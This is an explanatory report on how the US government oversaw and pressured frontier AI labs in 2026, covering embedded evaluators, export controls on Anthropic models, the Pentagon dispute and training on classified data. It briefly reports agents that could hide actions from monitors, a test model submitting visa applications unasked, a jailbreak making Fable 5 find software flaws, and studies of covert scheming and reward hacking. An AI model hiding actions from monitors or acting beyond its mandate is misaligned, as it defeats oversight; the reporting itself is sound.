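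The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, ending around 12 February 2027. The Force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

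Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on the accord, and Michael is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

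If this system works as planned, a Pentagon official will be among the first outsiders to hear when a civilian company loses control of a model. A civilian body such as CAISI could have received the reports instead. Sending them to the Pentagon may speed up the response to a serious cyberattack, which the armed forces are better equipped to handle, but it also means that officials used to secrecy will influence what the public hears about accidents. For now, the Force can threaten penalties for a late report but cannot impose them itself. Any penalty would have to come from contracts or other laws.

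In November the Justice Department set up a task force with a similar name. It is meant to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI, according to Novak in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Prosecutors as well as the Force may therefore take an interest when a lab reports a theft.

### Evaluators inside the labs

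The order's threshold and the risks CAISI tests for concern what a model could help a malicious person do. To assess whether a model might work against its own developer, an evaluator has to look at how the lab trains and uses the model. Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

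OpenAI had already let three outsiders investigate on site that summer, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Two were staff from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one was a researcher from another non-profit. They had six days, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

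In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two were escorted and used company devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose what was missing.

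In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced a larger programme with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Within agreed limits, it sets its own priorities.
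- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the intended task.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the programme to its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy those commitments but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

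The restrictions support his view. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual-property reasons, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics make the same complaint. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack. An employee would see colleagues' worries there and would not need permission to ask about them. OpenAI replied that assessors can request conversations with other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

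OpenAI does have something to lose from wider access. Labs fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and evaluators who know the details of a training run know the kind of research idea that is hardest to protect. That risk would justify secure devices and limits on evaluators' later employment. It is a weaker reason for the company to choose which employees an evaluator may speak to, because it could bind the evaluator to confidentiality instead.

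Some of Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its two planned reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work as essential to the agreement. One restriction is awkward, because Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

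Government testers can compare a model's answers with classified information and warn a power grid's operators of a threat, but neither the executive order nor the memorandum obliges them to tell the public what they find. Embedded evaluators can inform the public and examine a model's training as well as its behaviour, but they work at the lab's invitation. If OpenAI refuses them a document, they can do little more than report the refusal, whereas a government has legal and commercial ways to press the company.

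## How governments can compel a lab

In 2026 the US government used two means of compulsion against Anthropic and threatened a third. The Pentagon, a customer, demanded new terms for its use of Claude and blacklisted the company when it refused. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Shortly before the blacklisting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President make private companies put national defence first.

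The government can use export controls to stop a lab from supplying a model, and it might be able to use the Defense Production Act to force a lab to supply one. A customer normally has less power because it can only withdraw its own business, but the Pentagon, as a customer, also tried to take away a lab's business with other companies.

### When access counts as an export

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Because people can take knowledge abroad with them, the deemed-export rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to that person's home country. Even showing someone a controlled design or explaining it can require a licence. A chipmaker in California may therefore need one before a Chinese engineer in its own office opens a design file.

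Before June 2026, it was doubtful whether using a chatbot could count as a release. A model's answer sometimes could, and *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that testing an unreleased model's knowledge of weapons might release controlled information to the tester. But in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not yet have that power.

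### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and its foreign staff lost access too.

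Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials regularly send such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to named Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

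The letter extended the logic of the deemed-export rule to the use of a model, but it cited two other legal grounds. These were a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for invoking the second rule, because the models can reportedly find and exploit software flaws, but no precedent for using it to require licences worldwide. The firm also notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Commerce has withdrawn the controls, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

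The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in restoring its product, but the government published no evidence to the contrary. The Cairo Review considers it possible that officials had secret information about Chinese access to the models, but unlikely that this was their main reason for acting.

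On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not address Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government wider early access to some future models and their safeguards, teams for joint research and significant computing power. Anthropic says these promises partly reflect existing work, and no published document makes them a condition of lifting the controls. But Lutnick said the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment"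 with US interests (Fortune, 2026), so he evidently thought the government had obtained something.

### A veto without a licensing law

The US directive on Fable 5 let officials block a release without first publishing a standard or giving Anthropic a hearing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to follow a transparent process set out in statute. The company also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt all new releases, because no developer can prevent all such jailbreaks.

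An order to one lab can also influence labs that haven't received one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, but it could see what had just happened to Anthropic. RUSI describes the directive to Anthropic as a reminder that governments can command what companies offer voluntarily.

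Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the businesses and government users in allied countries who lost access had no contractual remedy.

The letter also covered Anthropic's own employees. Commerce could apply the same reasoning to an unreleased model and bar every foreign researcher from it. At a lab with many foreign researchers, this could nearly halt work on the model. But the government would still be preventing development rather than directing it, since it cannot use an export control to dictate what a lab trains instead.

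### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

The clearest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

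Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

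In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language. In January Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "all lawful uses" clause.

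Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Within days several civilian agencies stopped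 using Claude, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It sued in California over section 3252 of Title 10. On 9 March it also petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the designation under section 4713 of Title 41 (Anthropic, 2026).

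| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the designation | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

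The California court found very little support for the designation. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court the government backed away from that claim and argued that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's hostile statements to the press. The court concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. It also held that section 3252 did not authorise Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

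The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime.

In September the D.C. Circuit majority held that a supplier can be excluded under section 4713 without having bad intentions. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the majority's central reason, which was that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model after delivery. The majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but considered the error harmless. It also held that the exclusion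 resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

Some of the majority's evidence looks weaker in the California court's account. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. This was probably the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also relied on Anthropic's reported objection to a military operation. The California court described what seems to be the same episode as a question from an unnamed executive, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon Anthropic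 had no objection.

The majority's reasoning could apply to every frontier lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

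Until then, the Pentagon can enforce the designation in its own contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had to win only once to create risks for everyone involved. But contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, a much narrower requirement than the boycott Hegseth announced.

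### Whether a supplier may limit lawful use

The Pentagon argues that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that within those limits elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide. On this view, a company that adds its own rules takes part of that decision for itself. A practical objection is that no commander could rely on a weapon if using it could require the company's permission in the moment. Michael told the California court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. The D.C. Circuit's majority likewise accepted that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

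Anthropic says it never wanted to approve operations, and the California court found no evidence that the company had sought control beyond its usage policy. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human involvement and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

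Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is easier to defend than its limit on surveillance. It resembles a manufacturer's warning about how much weight a crane can lift, and the company that trained a model has good reason to know how the model fails. That argument will weaken if models become more reliable, or if the Pentagon's own tests show that Claude can do the job. The surveillance limit depends much more on a judgement that the law is inadequate. A company has no special authority to make that judgement for the country, though it can ask Congress to change the law.

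Even if Anthropic is wrong about surveillance, it can still be entitled to refuse to sell for that purpose. Companies commonly sell on conditions, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere, as Hegseth told Amodei the Pentagon could. The two limits had been in the Pentagon's terms from the beginning, and the Pentagon wanted to change the arrangement. Hegseth's stronger complaint, about a supplier that imposes new limits after the armed forces have come to depend on it, therefore doesn't fit this case.

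Governments can use procurement to set terms of use for labs that want their business. The White House memorandum of June 2026 added another term by requiring agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable a system in use. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and survived. Nine months later it was preparing to sell shares to the public, while the Pentagon replaced Claude on its classified networks. The courts helped it survive, because the wider boycott would have threatened much more of its revenue.

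The government gained no direct say over what Anthropic trains, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling could influence how other companies develop their models. If a model's tendency to refuse can disqualify its maker from Pentagon contracts, a lab that wants those contracts has a commercial reason to train that tendency out.

### The untested power to command

Congress passed the Defense Production Act at the start of the Korean War. It allows the President to make companies accept defence orders and fill them before others, and to allocate scarce materials and services. In 2020, for example, President Trump invoked it to make General Motors give priority to government orders for ventilators. The government can also use the Act to demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on it to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing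 clusters. The Cairo Review sees this requirement as an early step towards treating models as national-security assets.

Hegseth threatened a more drastic use: declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the two limits. Three days later he instead declared the company a danger to national security. The California court treated the threat as evidence that Hegseth did not fear sabotage. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but someone who expected Anthropic to sabotage Claude would not have proposed forcing the company to keep supplying it.

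Because Hegseth did not carry out the threat, no court has decided whether the Act permits what he threatened. An order for more of an existing product would be fairly conventional, but an order for Claude without usage limits is harder to classify, because the software might be identical and only the contract would change. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders ordinarily let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was such a term, and the government could reply that a term restricting national defence defeats the law's purpose. The rules also generally let a company refuse orders for something it makes only for its own use, so a lab might be able to refuse an order for a model it has never sold.

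The government would probably find it easiest to remove the contractual limits. The Pentagon already had Claude on systems that Anthropic could not reach, so the company would have lost its right to object but would not have had to do anything. If the model itself refused some tasks, however, Anthropic might have to retrain it. Under such an order, its researchers would have to make something new that they considered unsafe, and officials might struggle to tell whether they had done it properly. Some researchers would probably resign first. Directing a lab's development in this way would go well beyond ordering ventilators, and the government has not yet tried it on a frontier lab.

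## From running models on classified networks to training on classified data

Several labs have voluntarily agreed to adapt their models for the armed forces. How closely this ties a lab to the state depends largely on whether its model is only used on classified data or also trained on it. A model that summarises a classified report holds the text in temporary memory, and its weights don't change. Training on the report changes the weights, so traces of the text may remain in the model permanently.

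| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Who can touch them | What can return to the company | Is the result classified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished model on a classified network | A copy on secure servers; the company keeps the original | Cleared staff who run the network | Fault reports and general feedback, after review | The weights are not, but prompts and answers may be |
| A model adjusted with unclassified military data | The company's servers or a government cloud | Company engineers, if the contract allows | Possibly the adjusted weights | Usually not, but officials may be able to classify it |
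| A copy trained on classified data | A data centre approved for secrets | Cleared staff, with few from the company | Perhaps lessons about method, after review | In practice, yes |
| A frontier model trained from the start in a classified facility | That facility | Cleared staff only | Whatever the contract and officials allow | It depends on who paid and whose data went in |

Finished models are already in wide use on classified networks. Officials also have military versions of commercial models, though little is public about how these differ from the originals. The Pentagon has discussed training copies of these models on classified data. No frontier model is publicly known to have been trained from the start in a classified facility.

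### What the government may classify

President Obama set the main rules in Executive Order 13526, which he signed in 2009. Information can be classified only if it meets four conditions:

- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
- It belongs to a listed category, such as military plans, intelligence methods or technology that bears on national security.
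- The official can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

A powerful model could easily meet the conditions about subject and damage, but ownership is an obstacle. The government neither owns nor commissioned a model that a lab trained with its own money on data it gathered itself. The order defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access to the information. A licence for Claude lets an agency decide who uses its own copy, but gives it no authority over the weights in Anthropic's data centres. On a straightforward reading, officials cannot classify a commercial model just by deciding that it is dangerous.

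Government officials can classify what they learn about a lab's model. If NSA testers discover that an unreleased model can break into a particular military system, their report is government information and can be classified. The lab might never see the report, and classification law would not stop the lab from releasing the model. Officials would need some other power to stop the release, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5.

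If the Pentagon pays a lab to build a military version of its model, the new weights may count as information produced for the government, whatever the contract says about intellectual property. Officials could then classify that version and leave the commercial one unclassified. Training on classified data has a more certain effect, because anyone who restates classified information in a new form must carry over its classification. Weights are an unusual case because nobody can read a secret directly from them, but a model that can recite a secret effectively contains it.

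The ownership condition is in an executive order, so a President could rewrite it. If he then declared a company's property and speech secret, the company would have constitutional objections and would probably sue. Jason Ross Arnold's proposal to treat high-risk models and methods as state secrets would need a rewritten order, a new law, or contracts that gave the government a stake in the weights. Nuclear-weapons law is already an exception to the ownership condition, because its category of Restricted Data can cover information that private researchers produce on their own.

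### The July 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would develop agentic workflows, in which an AI system carries out a multi-step task. By March 2026 the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's contract, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*. A less noticed contract with Cyber Command, for "AI platform training", had brought OpenAI $3.5 million.

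All four companies' contracts with the Pentagon provided for an exchange of knowledge as well as money, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The labs could receive data sets for testing models on military tasks, plans for future use of AI, and briefings on missions and threats. In return, they would explain how their newest models perform, forecast where the technology is going, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and take part in simulated crises. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Some of these meetings would be classified.

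The briefings were meant partly to "inform development / release of technologies". Labs can ignore what they hear, but secret information could influence a commercial product without any classified documents entering the training data. For example, a cleared researcher might learn that a foreign military is exploiting a certain kind of software flaw. He isn't allowed to tell his uncleared colleagues, but he can suggest that the next model should be better at finding such flaws.

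The contracts also included plans for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That phrase does not specify whether the labs would refine separate military copies or the models they sell to everyone. Later versions of the contracts added more products, but the government redacted the descriptions.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data, told The Intercept that the labs' engineers are working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The released pages show closer cooperation than a software sale would need, but they are too heavily redacted to show how much joint engineering took place, or on which systems. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to another part of the deal, in which the labs forecast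 the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. She sees a conflict of interest and prefers independent assessors. Her objection is sound if the Pentagon treats the forecasts as its main evidence, but they are useful as one source among several because nobody else knows what the labs are about to build.

### Replacing Claude on the classified networks

In early 2026 the military had little choice of frontier models for classified work. iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*, a Reuters report from February, named Anthropic as the only AI company whose tools were available in classified settings, and only through third parties. The main third party was Palantir, whose Maven system helps the armed forces identify targets.

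The Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors after the company refused to allow all lawful uses of Claude. OpenAI's amended contract is dated 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. The Intercept reports that, under the contract, OpenAI embeds engineers in the military to help staff set up and use its system, and that the engineers can be sent to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted entirely. The records released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the difference may only reflect which records have been released.

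On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, which DW lists as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI) and the startup Reflection. Oracle brought the total to eight, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Less changed that day than the announcement suggested. OpenAI confirmed that its deal was the one it had announced in early March, and Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). A Pentagon official quoted by the Miami Herald said that some companies had active contracts and others had only agreements, with contracts to follow. Reflection had not yet released a model.

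The agreements allow "lawful operational use", close to the wording Anthropic had rejected. A person familiar with the agreement said at least one company still obtained language on human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive that week to refuse all classified work, arguing that harmful uses might occur without their knowledge.

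According to TechSpot, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the secure cloud systems on which models run, so the Pentagon does not have to build new ones. A copy of a lab's model may therefore be on servers that belong to neither the lab nor the government. Models can also run on much smaller systems. BigBear.ai, a defence contractor, sells a device that runs them with no outside connection and can handle top-secret compartmented intelligence (ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage*). Each additional site is another place from which someone might steal the weights, unless they are already public.

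Nvidia's Nemotron models are open, and Reflection is working on open models too. The Pentagon can inspect and modify an open model itself, so using one is the easiest way to train on classified data without showing it to a supplier. The supplier also has much less opportunity to object to how the military uses the result. But the military gives up whatever advantage the closed frontier models have.

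By 10 September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude, according to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He said the Maven work had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whichever company made it.

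The military needed a little over six months to replace most of a system it had called exquisite. A finished model is fairly easy to replace because the military's knowledge is in its documents and staff, and the next model can read the same documents. If the Pentagon had trained Claude on years of secret reports, it would have had to repeat that training with a new model, and would have had a stronger reason to force Anthropic to keep cooperating.

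### Versions tuned for the military

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined it on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified information. The platform has had more than 1.7 million users. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon's chief AI officer was looking at extending it to higher classification levels.

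DefenseScoop, which published both of Vincent's reports, described the models in September as "military-tuned". That can mean that a supplier has given the model standing instructions, loosened the filters around it, connected it to military documents or trained it further. Only further training changes the weights. The published features of ChatGPT Mil are chat, files, projects and custom assistants, none of which needs new weights. The description is therefore poor evidence that any lab has trained a model on military data.

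One official who used GenAI.mil told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. He could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to his inbox. This is one anonymous user's impression, based on unclassified work, but it suggests that a military version can be less useful than the commercial product even when the underlying model is similar.

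Reducing refusals would be a stronger reason to change the weights, because much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from training. OpenAI agreed in February to drop many of its usual restrictions for GenAI.mil users. Biddle (2026) then reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one of the released contract documents includes a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft from the Pentagon, that it rejected the language and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that OpenAI agreed to the clause.

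Their account may be right, but some of the evidence counts against it. The Intercept had requested only signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, shows that OpenAI accepted some version of an amendment with the same number. The records establish that the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

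In principle, a lab could take a model trained on unclassified military data back to its own servers and reuse what the model had learned. OpenAI says that data from GenAI.mil stays in the government's environment and does not train its public or commercial models, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Unclassified data can also become sensitive in bulk. Thousands of supply orders for items such as cold-weather boots may together show where a brigade is about to go, even though a single order would not. The rules allow officials to classify such a compilation, so a model tuned on one could become classified even if none of the individual documents was.

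### The plan to train on secrets

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Its source was an unnamed US defence official. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises how this would work:

1. The Pentagon would first train and test models on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well they perform.
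2. It would then place a copy of a company's model in an accredited data centre and combine it with classified data.
3. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see it only in rare cases, and only with a clearance.

Training on classified data is attractive because years of surveillance reports and battlefield assessments might teach a model code names, equipment and patterns of behaviour that no commercial model has learned. The model could then use them without an analyst first having to find the right document.

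But agencies also rely on document lookup to control access. When a finished model answers a question by looking up classified files, the system can check the user's clearance before opening each one. Training mixes all the files into one set of weights, where the system can't check clearance file by file. Language models can also repeat text they were trained on. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and phone numbers. If a military model were trained on a report naming an informant in a port city, it might reveal that name to an analyst who has no right to see the report but asks who the Americans know there.

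A leak from the model would probably reach other cleared staff first. The Pentagon could admit only users who are cleared for everything in the training data, but there may be very few of them. It could train a separate model for each compartment, but this would cost more and each model would learn less. It could also train the model to withhold secrets or screen its answers, but persistent users have repeatedly found ways around such safeguards. Agencies could reduce the risk by choosing data that many users are already entitled to see, such as technical manuals, and by keeping informants' names out of training.

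The lab could not take back the copy trained on classified data, because there is no reliable way to remove one fact from a model's weights and prove it is gone, as a reviewer can black out a paragraph in a report. The copy's answers could also contain secrets, so the lab could not freely use them to train its next model. The lab might still learn something about method, for example that a certain order of training works better. Officials could approve sharing that lesson, and a cleared engineer might remember it even if they didn't.

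The military would have to repeat the classified training whenever it wanted a newer base model, so a classified copy would tend to be behind the lab's best model in general ability. It might still be better at a specialised skill that depends on secret data.

The lab and the military would also each lack some of the information needed to judge the model. Most of the lab's researchers could not see the classified data, and the military might not know enough about how the lab made the original model. The Brennan Center for Justice already questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check proprietary systems and monitor their performance.

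Neither the Pentagon nor any lab has announced that training of a frontier model on classified data has begun. The computing facilities and model-sharing that the White House memorandum calls for would make such training easier, but agencies also need them to run finished models. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way, since the memorandum has a classified annex and such a programme would probably be secret.

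### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories already combine secret data, large computers and private AI models. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national-security research. Sandia is developing AI tools to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. Both are weapons laboratories, as is Lawrence Livermore. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the laboratories can offer AI companies decades of scientific records, many of which were never prepared for training AI. It says they can also offer supercomputers that simulate weapons effects, nuclear reactions and ageing materials in detail that nobody else can match.

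The simulations matter because AI labs are running short of good training data. A model could suggest an experiment, a supercomputer could simulate it, and the results could train a better model. Congress has provided $150 million through 2026 for the national laboratories to build "transformational artificial intelligence models" with industry. That is less than RAND's figure for training Gemini Ultra. The national laboratories already own their supercomputers, so their money goes further, but the sum suits specialised scientific models and would not pay for a new frontier model.

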